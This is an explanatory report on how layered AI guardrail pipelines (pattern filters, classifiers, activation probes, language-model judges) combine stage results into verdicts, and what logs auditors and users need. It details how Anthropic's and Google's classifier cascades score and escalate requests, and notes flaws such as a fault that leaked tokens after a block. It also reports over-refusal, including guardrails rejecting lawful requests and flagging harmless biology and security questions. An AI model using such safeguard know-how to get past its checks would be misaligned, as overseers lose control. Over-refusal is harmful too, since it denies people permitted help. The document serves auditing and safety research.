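# Explaining the verdicts of multi-stage AI guardrail pipelines to auditors and affected users

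## Guardrail pipelines, their verdicts and the people who ask why

A guardrail is a check, outside an AI model or attached to it, that can allow, change, reroute or block a request, an answer or an action. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, coding tools and AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions such as sending email or querying a database) to stop them from helping with a crime, leaking a card number or doing something nobody asked for. Many products run several guardrails, which together form a guardrail pipeline. Each guardrail is a stage, and the pipeline's overall outcome for one request is the verdict.

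Developers stack guardrails because any single one will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Developers put safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. But stacking also makes it harder to explain why a request was blocked. The person who made it usually sees one short message. The pipeline may combine a word list from one supplier, a classifier from another and a rule that the company wrote itself, and any of them, or several at once, may have blocked the request.

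### The kinds of stage

*SoK* (2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and sorts the guardrails by technique into rule-based, model-based and language-model-based. For explaining verdicts, it helps to split the rule-based category into two and add people as another category.

A pattern filter searches text for listed words or for regular expressions, templates that match, say, any sixteen-digit number. It either finds a match or doesn't, and when it does, the matching text is most of the explanation.

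A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to return a score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the pipeline acts on any score at or above it. A score of 0.81 comes with no reasons, and the engineers could have chosen a different threshold. Some designs use two thresholds. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a gate that blocks prompts with high scores and admits those with low scores. For prompts in between, the gate lets the language model answer and then checks the answer.

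A language-model judge takes a request and a policy as input and generates a written judgment, often with a rationale. The rationale is also generated text, so it may not describe what produced the judgment.

A written rule tests facts about the request or the person making it. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system in which a rule can stop a database agent from contacting the email service directly, whatever the message contains. Such rules are easy to state, but they fail when the pipeline has the wrong facts or never checks them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrails respect permissions that people actually hold. One set-up, built on the model Qwen3.5-27B, blocked every forbidden action but also rejected lawful requests in every repetition.

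Last comes human review, where the pipeline holds a request until a person has looked at it.

The model behind the guardrails can also refuse requests, and a user can't easily tell its refusals from a guardrail's. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that the guardrail's share of a system's refusals ranged from none to nearly all, depending on what text the guardrail read.

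### From stage results to a verdict

A combination rule turns the stage results into a verdict. The simplest rule blocks a request if any stage blocks it. Kachuee and colleagues use a graded version with four possible results: block, ask the user to confirm, send the agent feedback, or allow. When stages disagree, the most restrictive result applies. *Jev-Guard* (2026) ranks "block" above "ask" and "ask" above "allow", and turns a weak "allow" (a score under 0.55) into "ask". In automated runs, "ask" stops the action just as "block" does, so a person's request can be stopped even when no stage returned "block".

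Other rules give some stages priority. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that admits any request matching a list of known harmless patterns, even if the classifier flags it. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that favour blocking. Its model predicts whether a prompt is safe and also which category of harm or type of jailbreak it belongs to. The extra predictions can change "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so a user could be blocked even though the main safety prediction was "safe". Stage results alone therefore don't determine a verdict. A harmless-pattern match plus a classifier warning means "admit" under *SAFESHIELD*'s rule and "block" under "any block blocks", so whoever reconstructs the case needs to know which combination rule was in force.

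The order of the checks also matters. In a cascade, a check that needs little compute runs on everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Many pipelines also use early exit, stopping at the first check that blocks. *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lets an input guardrail reject a request and end all further processing, or alter the request before the next stage receives it. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that when guardrails alter the input while running in parallel, the results can differ from a sequential run.

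Pipelines that run their stages in parallel can still exit early. In Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, part of a commercial gateway between users and AI models, all guards start together. The first one to block or crash decides the outcome, and the software cancels the rest. If two guards would both have blocked a request, the response reflects whichever answered faster, so the recorded reason for the same request could change when one supplier's server is slow. A crash returns a different error code from a block, but an outage can still look like a refusal to someone who doesn't know the codes.

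### An illustration: the bank's assistant

A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant. Two classifiers estimate how likely a request is to break the bank's usage policy, and a written rule covers investment questions. A customer who has not yet verified their identity asks where to put their retirement savings.

| Stage | When it acts | This customer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | Runs on every request, escalates at 0.50 or above | 0.62 | Escalates |
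| Second classifier | Runs only on escalated requests, blocks at 0.70 or above | 0.81 | Blocks |
| Written rule | Blocks investment questions from unverified customers | Investment question, unverified | Blocks |

Any block blocks the request, so the bank's whole policy fits on two lines. The assistant refuses if

(first score ≥ 0.50 **and** second score ≥ 0.70) **or**
(investment question **and** unverified customer).

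Call a smallest set of facts that is enough by itself to produce the denial a *reason*. This customer has two. One consists of the two scores, and it needs both, because with a first score of 0.45 the second classifier would never have run. The other consists of the topic and the missing verification. Neither depends on the other, and taking either away leaves the customer refused. (Logicians have methods for listing all such reasons in larger systems.)

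Suppose the stages run in the order of the table, with early exit. The second classifier blocks the request, and the pipeline stops before the rule runs. The log contains the scores 0.62 and 0.81 and the verdict "blocked", but nothing about verification. The bank truthfully tells the customer that a safety filter flagged the wording. When the customer rewords the question, the first score drops to 0.30 and the request reaches the rule, which blocks it, so to the customer, the bank seems to have changed its explanation.

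Besides an awkward second message, the customer could get a false explanation. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, and the natural one here is "with a second score below 0.70, the assistant would have answered". Nobody could tell from the log that this is false. Putting the rule first only moves the problem, since the customer would then go through an identity check before reaching the classifiers.

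The bank could fix this easily by running the rule even after a block and logging the result, since checking a topic label and an account status takes very little computation. For stages that take much more, it could instead use replay, which means running the recorded case again through the same version of the pipeline. This works only if the old version still exists. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, which documents the guardrail service of Amazon's cloud business, states that AWS periodically and automatically updates the models under its guardrails. A bank that relied on such a service could keep its own settings unchanged and still get a different verdict a year later.

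The example of the invented bank is realistic, since AWS suggests its guardrails for banking applications that need to block requests for illegal investment advice. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), someone asks how to invest for retirement so as to generate $5,000 a month. The guardrail blocks the question, the record lists a denied topic, "Fiduciary Advice", and the user reads: "I apologize, but I am not able to provide fiduciary advice." This refusal is decent because it names the subject, but it doesn't suggest what the user could do next. The record also lists only the checks that detected something by default, so a missing entry might mean that a filter passed the text or that nobody had switched the filter on. AWS supplies entries for checks that detected nothing on request, but not for word filters or regular expressions. Zhou and colleagues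 record passes as well as blocks in what they call a Decision Trace, because they consider letting a request continue a decision too. When passes are recorded, a missing entry means that the stage did not run.

### What an auditor needs and what a customer needs

An auditor may be a compliance officer, a regulator's inspector or an outside researcher. Part of the work is reconstructing a single verdict, typically after a complaint. *Brain API* (2026), which proposes a control layer for AI agents, lists six questions that an auditor would ask after the fact and counts how many the auditor could answer from the record alone. The auditor could answer all six from the paper's proposed full decision record, but only two from an ordinary admission log, which holds one proposal and one verdict. The perfect score is unsurprising because the questions come from the paper itself. The ordinary log's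 low score is more informative, because one of the questions it leaves unanswered is whether anyone could reproduce the decision.

Reconstructing the verdict on the bank customer's request would require the text of the request, both scores, the thresholds and classifier versions in force that day, the wording of the rule, the customer's verification status at that moment, the order of the stages, the combination rule and a record of any stage that did not run. Real systems record some of this. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) logs the decision, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome, among other fields, for every interaction. It keeps raw prompts out of its routine metrics, which better protects privacy but means that nobody could replay a case from those metrics.

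Design documents are a poor substitute for records of what actually ran. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined 5,000 decisions made by a defence they had built, which combines rules, a similarity score and optional review by a language model. In the version without that review, the documented block threshold produced denials only among the first 48 requests. Every later denial came from a guard meant for the model's *output*, which had been running on a copy of the input. An explanation based on the published description would have named the wrong stage for those later denials, and even the developers had not known which stage was responsible.

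The auditor's other task is to test the system as a whole, especially how often it flags harmless requests (false positives). The same audit found a false-positive rate of 1.51% counting only denials, and 11.70% counting referrals to a human as well. The pipeline referred 68.5% of all traffic. Adding the language-model reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into denials, so the people who made those requests were refused instead of having to wait. This did not change the headline figures that count referrals as flags.

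*Persona Guardrail* points out that a block rate is not a false-positive rate, which requires cases whose right answer someone has established independently. Rates from a single stage can also mislead, because a later stage receives only what earlier stages send it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) gives an example from AttriGuard, a guardrail for agents' actions. AttriGuard's late, strict check blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones, but more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it. Over the whole pipeline, AttriGuard blocked 36% of unauthorised actions and 47% of authorised ones. That difference could be chance, but the overall results do not show the protection that the late check's figures suggest.

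Such testing requires request-level records. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) does not test its early-exit thresholds, because only aggregate data were available.

The bank's customer, by contrast, needs the refusal explained in ordinary words, not as a figure of 0.81. They want to correct what they can, either by completing the identity check or, if they already have, by getting the bank to fix its out-of-date record. They may also want to contest the decision even if the facts are right, which requires enough detail to argue against and a person with the power to reverse it. Writing about networks of connected devices, Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) warn in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* that what is meaningful to a technical auditor may be very different from what is meaningful to a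 user.

Auditors and customers need different information as well as different wording. An auditor reconstructing the event needs to know what stopped the request, and can correctly record "the second classifier". The customer wants to know what it would take to get an answer. Naming the second classifier gives them only part of that, so a message that is accurate for the auditor's purpose can be useless to the customer.

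### Explaining a verdict and justifying it

An explanation describes how a verdict arose, while a justification gives grounds for finding it acceptable. The bank can explain its refusal completely by stating that the score of 0.81 was above the threshold of 0.70. This doesn't justify the refusal, because it doesn't show why the threshold is 0.70, whether the classifier works well on questions about pensions, or whether unverified customers should be denied general information about investing.

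*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the records that AI agents leave behind, makes a similar distinction. Something can influence a decision without being evidence for it, as when a false item in an agent's memory causes an action. The survey therefore separates a view of what happened during a run from a view of which evidence supports the result, and shows that neither can replace the other. *Jev-Guard* builds a related separation into the pipeline itself. It outputs a finding of harm separately from the decision on whether to stop the action, because harmful material can have a legitimate use, as when an investigator saves a phishing email. If a log recorded only "unsafe", a reader could not tell whether that finding contributed to the refusal.

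A bank can also present a justification as if it were an explanation. The rule on unverified customers is easy to defend, so the bank might be tempted to cite it in every refusal, including this one, where the rule never ran. The citation would be of some use to the customer, who needs to be verified anyway, but it would be a false account of what happened, and an auditor who relied on it would inspect the wrong stage.

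### Decision provenance and reviewability

Two proposals from a Cambridge research group describe what an organisation should record so that others can later check such accounts, though both predate today's language-model guardrails.

Data provenance is the practice of recording where data came from, where it went and what happened to it on the way. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) apply this to whole chains of systems. Decision provenance covers the inputs that led to a decision, the components and organisations involved, and the effects that followed. They describe uses for these records at three stages. At design time, the records show which sources the training data came from. At run time, they show each model's inputs and outputs, and can trigger an intervention, for instance when incoming data differ from the training data. In a later investigation, they help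 an auditor find the relevant component or company and examine only that one closely. Users might also be able to see in advance where their data would go and what decisions could follow.

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing such records. An application can log what its programmers thought worth disclosing, or the underlying platform can observe all the data that pass through it. Platform-level capture would help the bank by showing that no request ever reached the written rule, even if no programmer had thought to log skipped stages. It would also produce a great deal of data.

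Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extend the analysis from data flows to the people and institutions around them. They draw on English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body mostly examine whether the process was proper, for example whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. That law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Reviewability means keeping records that make this kind of scrutiny possible for an automated process, from the initial idea through to any complaints. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the approach but do not propose holding private firms to the legal standards for public bodies. They divide the process into four stages containing twelve steps in total. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the invented bank.

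| Stage of the process | Records to keep | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning: problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Aims, assessments of risk, contracts with suppliers | Why it wanted a rule on investment questions, who sold it the second classifier |
| Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data, choices in preparing them, test results | What examples the classifiers learned from, how they did on harmless questions |
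| Decision-making: deployment, use, consequences | Inputs, outputs, versions, times, what staff did, what followed | The two scores, the thresholds, the customer's status, the message sent |
| Investigation: audit, disclosure | Grounds and findings of audits, what the organisation released and to whom | The handling of the complaint, any change to the pipeline afterwards |

Most guardrail logs cover only part of the third row. The reasons for setting the threshold at 0.70 belong to the first two rows, so an auditor with a perfect run-time log could see why the request was refused but still be unable to judge the refusal. Within the third row, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because day-to-day practice tends to drift from the specification. The 48-request threshold is a good example of their concern.

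They want organisations to record information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who will receive it, rather than record everything. Too much information hides things as effectively as too little, whether or not anyone intends that. They are also sceptical of giving explanations of models to the people affected and leaving them to do the checking, since those people often had little choice about facing the system.

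Singh and colleagues think the hardest problem is capturing records consistently across organisations with different technology and competing incentives. Somebody also has to decide how long to keep the records and who may see them, since they can be sensitive. The companies that hold the records may be liable for what is in them, which makes it harder to trust the records and is one argument for logs that reveal tampering. Provenance data also soon become too complicated for a non-specialist to read. Cobbe and colleagues add that detailed records about people create privacy risks and may attract law enforcement or surveillance programmes, and that even good records can miss the wider business in which a system sits. Records also don't compel anyone to act, so a customer who had the bank's entire log would still need somebody with the authority to lift the block.

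## How classifier cascades at Anthropic and Google reach a verdict

The invented bank's two classifiers form a small cascade, because the first determines which requests reach the second. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google published detailed accounts of real cascades. Anthropic's cascade guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's work concerns requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Both cascades start with a probe, a very small classifier that takes its input from the internal workings of the model it guards.

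### Why Anthropic scores the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates example conversations from the list, and the developers use them to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. An auditor can read the constitution to learn what the classifiers should block, but their actual verdicts depend on what they learned from the examples.

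The team set the thresholds by trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise in false positives of 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. An early prototype had refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

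*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which replaces the separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This classifier scores the answer together with the prompt, because a harmful answer can look harmless on its own. It scores the prompt first and then the growing answer, a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the system can stop the answer partway through.

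This makes a verdict harder to explain from the prompt alone. A user can ask an innocent question and have the answer blocked because of something the model wrote. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question could get an answer on a second try. An auditor could not reconstruct either result from a log that holds only the prompt.

### What the probe computes

A language model processes text in layers, and at every token each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The sum is a raw score, or logit, which a standard function σ converts into a number between 0 and 1:

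score = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for the constant. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer, which the guarded model already computes, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

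A single token can get a high score by accident, so during training the team averages the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. The training labels also cause a problem, because they apply to whole exchanges while the probe must score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half on the shared opening. The team therefore gives most weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest, which lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless.

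In operation, the system instead smooths the scores with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average and needs only one stored number. This can produce a different score from the method used in training. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave the newest token a weight of one half. At that setting, an isolated spike immediately adds half its height to the average, while in a 16-token window it adds one sixteenth. An auditor who recalculated a score from the description of the training would get the wrong number.

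### How Anthropic's probe escalates a request

The probe runs on every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%.

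Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, compares escalation to passing a request to a manager. That comparison fits an intermediate version of the system, in which a lightweight classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a better one. In the final version, however, the first stage's logit still counts toward the result, with slightly more weight than the second stage's. The team combined the two stages because they tend to make different mistakes, and together they missed fewer harmful exchanges than either did alone.

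The cascades use much less computing. If the older pair of separate classifiers uses 100 units, a single exchange classifier uses 150, the intermediate cascade 27.8 and the final cascade 3.5. Anthropic says the final cascade uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

### Google's two thresholds

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini products, but the figures here come from their experiments. These probes score only the prompt, so the verdict does not depend on the model's answer.

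Google's probe takes activations from a single layer in the middle of the model and passes them through a small neural network. The version the team selected then slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest. In very long prompts, where a harmful request may be a tiny part of the text, a plain average over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests, while the selected probe missed 3%.

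A log could also record which ten tokens made up the highest-scoring window, to show an auditor where to look. Those tokens don't fully explain the score, because the activations at each token also reflect the text before it.

The cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If p is the probe's score for a prompt, then

- verdict = harmless, if p ≤ τ₁
- verdict = the language model's decision, if τ₁ < p < τ₂
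- verdict = harmful, if p ≥ τ₂

If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the prompt goes through without further checks. If the score falls between the two thresholds, the system asks a general language model to classify the prompt and uses that model's decision. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, it alone determines the verdict, and the language model doesn't run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested improving cascades both with Anthropic's blended score and with a first stage that sorts requests into harmless, harmful and unsure.

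Kramár and colleagues also considered switching at random between pairs of thresholds, which can give a better trade-off between computing cost and accuracy on some budgets. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness, and they prefer fixed thresholds partly because these are easier to debug. Fixed thresholds also make verdicts easier to replay, because under a random policy the log would have to record which pair the system used.

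With the best setting, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The discrepancy would matter to an auditor because this share determines how many verdicts rest on the probe alone.

### Who bears the errors

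A threshold reflects a choice about which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues made this choice explicit by giving a weight of 50 to the error rate on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the error rate on harmless prompts about security, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. They then looked for the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, a set of examples kept apart from the training data.

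The training set had only 3,175 examples, of which 1,206 were ordinary prompts and the rest attacks. The validation data included 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 short attack prompts but no harmless security questions. The weight of 2 therefore did not affect the threshold, though it did affect how the team ranked methods on the final test.

On that test, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.71% of harmless security questions and 11.48% of harmless longer conversations about security. A security student would run into the guardrail roughly ten times as often as someone with an ordinary coding question. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and the same probe design then flagged only 2.01% of the harmless security questions but missed 16.71% of short attack prompts. The team raised the weight to 5 because the classifiers were missing too many attacks, and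 the selected probe missed 8.58%. A student who asks why the system flagged their question could fairly be told about this trade-off, which the score doesn't show.

Anthropic's design has a similar problem, though the paper gives less detail. For most comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, they found the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

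### Ten million requests a day

A popular chatbot receives so many requests that even a low false positive rate produces many false positives. Their number is the false positive rate multiplied by the number of harmless requests. Because harmful requests make up a tiny share of traffic, ten million requests a day include roughly ten million harmless ones.

| System and what the rate measures | Rate | Requests per day |
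|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first version: added refusals in 5,000 conversations | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Anthropic's final cascade: share of all traffic flagged | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Google's selected probe alone: ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 70,000 |
| The same probe design with less weight on missed attacks | 0.21% | 21,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone as a classifier: ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 30,000 |

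The table doesn't show that Anthropic's system is better than Google's, because the two screen for different dangers. Harmless coding questions resemble requests for cyberattacks more closely than most conversations resemble requests for weapons. Google's rates are also for single classifiers on test sets, while Anthropic's 0.05% is for a whole cascade on real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues define Anthropic's 0.05% figure as the share of all queries refused, including any that deserved it, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. On the paper's definition, at most 5,000 of 10 million daily requests would be false positives, and the true number is probably close to that. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day, and the cascade catches them all, the other 4,900 flags (98%) would fall on harmless requests. A flag is therefore weak evidence that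 the person did anything wrong.

The summary also reports that refusals fell 87% from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure came from a small sample and a classifier for chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of that traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

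A person's risk of a false alarm also grows with each request. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the false alarm rate of each check. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Real flags are not independent, since a biologist keeps asking about biology, so some people will be flagged many times and most people never.

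### What a score means to a reader

The bank's second classifier gave its customer a score of 0.81, but the probability that the request was harmful almost certainly differs from 81%. Developers often train such classifiers on a mixture of prompts that is very different from real traffic. In the earlier Anthropic study, half of the roughly 70,000 training prompts were harmful. If 0.81 were an accurate probability for that mixture, only one real request in 100,000 were harmful, and real requests otherwise resembled the training examples, the same score would mean about a one in 23,000 chance that the request was harmful.

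Comparing the score with those of other requests would be more informative. A company could say, for instance, that a request scored higher than 99.9% of a named set of ordinary conversations, though this result would depend on the set. Gao set thresholds on one group of AI agent tasks to produce false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but on new tasks they produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20%. Gao also calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases before certifying any threshold with 95% confidence for a false-alarm limit of 5%. The same formula gives about 3,000 cases for a limit of 0.1%.

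A reader also cannot work out the grounds from the probe's weights. Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GateWatch* that individual activations rarely correspond to recognisable concepts. They instead built small classifiers with readable rules, such as "the first or second feature is present and the third is absent". Each feature is a pattern in the activations that can often be described in words. Across 24 tasks, the rules used about four features on average and reached 80.5% accuracy, about one percentage point below a classifier that used some 16,000 features. The loss of accuracy is small, but a guardrail that was wrong on one request in five would be unusable as the only check. The descriptions also come from a separate database, so a readable rule could still describe a feature wrongly.

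Another limit of Anthropic's score is that it measures only overall harmfulness. It doesn't show which line of the constitution a request came under, so even a company that wanted to tell the user the topic would need more than the score. Some guardrails also write out a reason for the verdict, but this has its own problems.

### Which stage caused the block?

This question often has no single answer in Anthropic's cascade. Suppose, using made-up thresholds, that the system escalates any exchange with a probe logit above −1 and blocks any with a final score of 0 or more.

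| Request | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.20 | Block |
| B | −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.08 | Block |

For request A, the second classifier leaned towards "harmless", but the probe outweighed it. For request B, the probe leaned towards "harmless", but the classifier outweighed it. A log entry reading "blocked by second-stage classifier" would correctly record where request A was blocked but would be misleading about why. Two counterfactual explanations are true of request A, but the user can't act on either. The system would have allowed the request with a probe logit below about 0.82, or with a classifier logit below about −3.67.

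The probe's influence on a verdict depends on how widely each logit varies as well as on the weights, so a weight of 0.55 doesn't make the probe 55% responsible. If its logits ranged from −10 to 10 and the classifier's from −2 to 2, the probe would dominate nearly every verdict. The most accurate short explanation is that the combined score was too high, with both logits attached for anyone who needs them.

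Google's design makes it clearer which stage caused a verdict. When the score reaches the upper threshold, the probe alone caused it. As with the bank's early exit, the log can't show whether the later stage would have disagreed. When the score falls between the thresholds, the probe sends the prompt to the language model, which makes the decision. An explanation of a block therefore has to state which range the score fell in.

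### When the classifier or the threshold changes

If a company changes a threshold but not the classifier, the logged scores are still valid, and an auditor can use them to identify which past verdicts would have been different. However, if the company lowers the threshold for escalation, some past requests that stopped at the first stage would have gone to the second. Those requests have no second-stage score, so the auditor would need to replay them to get one.

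Retraining is harder to deal with, because the old and new probes' logits are on different scales. Retraining can change the result even without new data. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best in validation. The others had the same design and training examples but would have treated some requests differently.

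Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a large change of this kind. Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier that flagged almost all biology questions. The system passed these to a less capable model, a step called a fallback. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the constitution, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. A person whose question about a lab result triggered a fallback in July might have received Fable 5's own answer a month later.

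The July verdict was still correct under the system in force at the time. But an auditor who compared monthly totals without knowing about the update might conclude that people had stopped asking about dangerous biology. Anthropic also says that it can adjust the "safety margin", a band of low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, and that it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some false positives therefore result from a deliberate choice, and an honest explanation would disclose this. A company could separate the effects of an update from changes in what people ask by running the old and new versions on the same recorded requests.

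### What the log would need

The two designs call for somewhat different records.

| Record | Anthropic's cascade | Google's cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Prompt, and the answer up to the stop | Prompt |
| Probe | Version, smoothed logit, token position | Version, highest score, position of that window |
| Routing | Escalation threshold | Both thresholds and the range the score fell in |
| Second stage | Classifier version and logit, or "did not run" | Language model version, its instructions and decision, or "did not run" |
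| Combination | Both weights, final score, final threshold | Covered by the routing |
| Guarded model | Exact version | Exact version |

The last row affects how an auditor can check a score. An auditor can rerun a separate classifier with only the text and a copy of that classifier, but a probe also needs the activations of the model it was built for. Storing these for every request would take too much space, so the practical way to check a probe's score is to run the recorded text through the same version of the guarded model again. Once the company retires that model, nobody can repeat the calculation, and auditors have to trust the logged score.

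The log should also record what the user received. While testing Anthropic's first version, Sharma and colleagues found a fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A log of only scores and thresholds would have shown that the answer was blocked at the right moment, even though the user kept receiving text.

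## Guardrail models that state their own reasons

A probe outputs a score without a reason, so some recent guardrails give a reason along with the label. The Lightweight Explainable Guardrail (LEG) marks the words that support its label. LR-GUARD labels the text without writing any reasoning and can produce a readable argument afterwards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy as input and writes out its reasoning before it labels the text.

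### LEG: marking the words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a small model with two outputs. An encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text. A prompt classifier combines these lists into one label, "safe" or "unsafe", and a word classifier uses the same lists to label each token separately. The prompt classifier doesn't use the word classifier's output, so LEG could mark words that had no influence on the prompt's label, and only testing can show whether it does.

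The training prompts come from three public collections, AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Their labels cover whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to find the words that mattered. Language models tend to go along with a leading question, so the researchers asked the model both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They kept the answers only if both agreed with the known label, and then kept only the words that appeared in both. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", this left "hack" and "steal personal data". Between 66% and 86% of the prompts in each collection received word labels this way.

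Islam and Surdeanu report accuracy as F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that a guardrail flags with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. The largest LEG, with 304 million parameters, scored 87.5 out of 100 on AEGIS2.0, about the same as guardrails with 8 billion parameters. Its errors depend heavily on the training data. The XSTest question set includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. LEG flagged 1.6% of these harmless questions after training on WildGuardMix and 22% after training on AEGIS2.0. If LEG blocked a programmer's question and marked the word "kill", that explanation would not tell the programmer how much the training data affects such errors.

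The marked words matched GPT-4o-mini's with an F1 of 66 to 80, depending on the collection. One human expert also marked 50 prompts from each collection, and there the match was weaker, at 50 to 66. The expert and GPT-4o-mini often disagreed only about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

### LR-GUARD: deciding first, writing later

LR-GUARD learned from ARBITER, an earlier model that Islam, Alam and Surdeanu designed in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then decides which case is stronger and labels the prompt, quoting the offending phrases if the label is "unsafe". Writing all this takes nearly ten seconds per prompt when prompts run one at a time.

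*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-GUARD, a faster successor to ARBITER from the same team. LR-GUARD replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 extra tokens, called slots, that follow the prompt and carry activations instead of words. Eight slots represent the safe case, eight the unsafe case and sixteen the comparison. The model processes all the slots in one pass, then outputs the winning case, the label and the offending phrases.

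LR-GUARD combines Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which the team left unchanged, with two small trained add-ons called adapters. One adapter makes the decision, and the other turns the slots into text on request. The team trained LR-GUARD to give the correct label, match ARBITER's activations and label probabilities, and reproduce ARBITER's written arguments. They used the same three collections as for LEG, including the word labels from GPT-4o-mini.

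LR-GUARD had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test collection. To check the reconstructed text, one person compared 100 traces with ARBITER's. All three parts kept ARBITER's meaning in 72 traces, and the comparison's conclusion matched LR-GUARD's label in 85.

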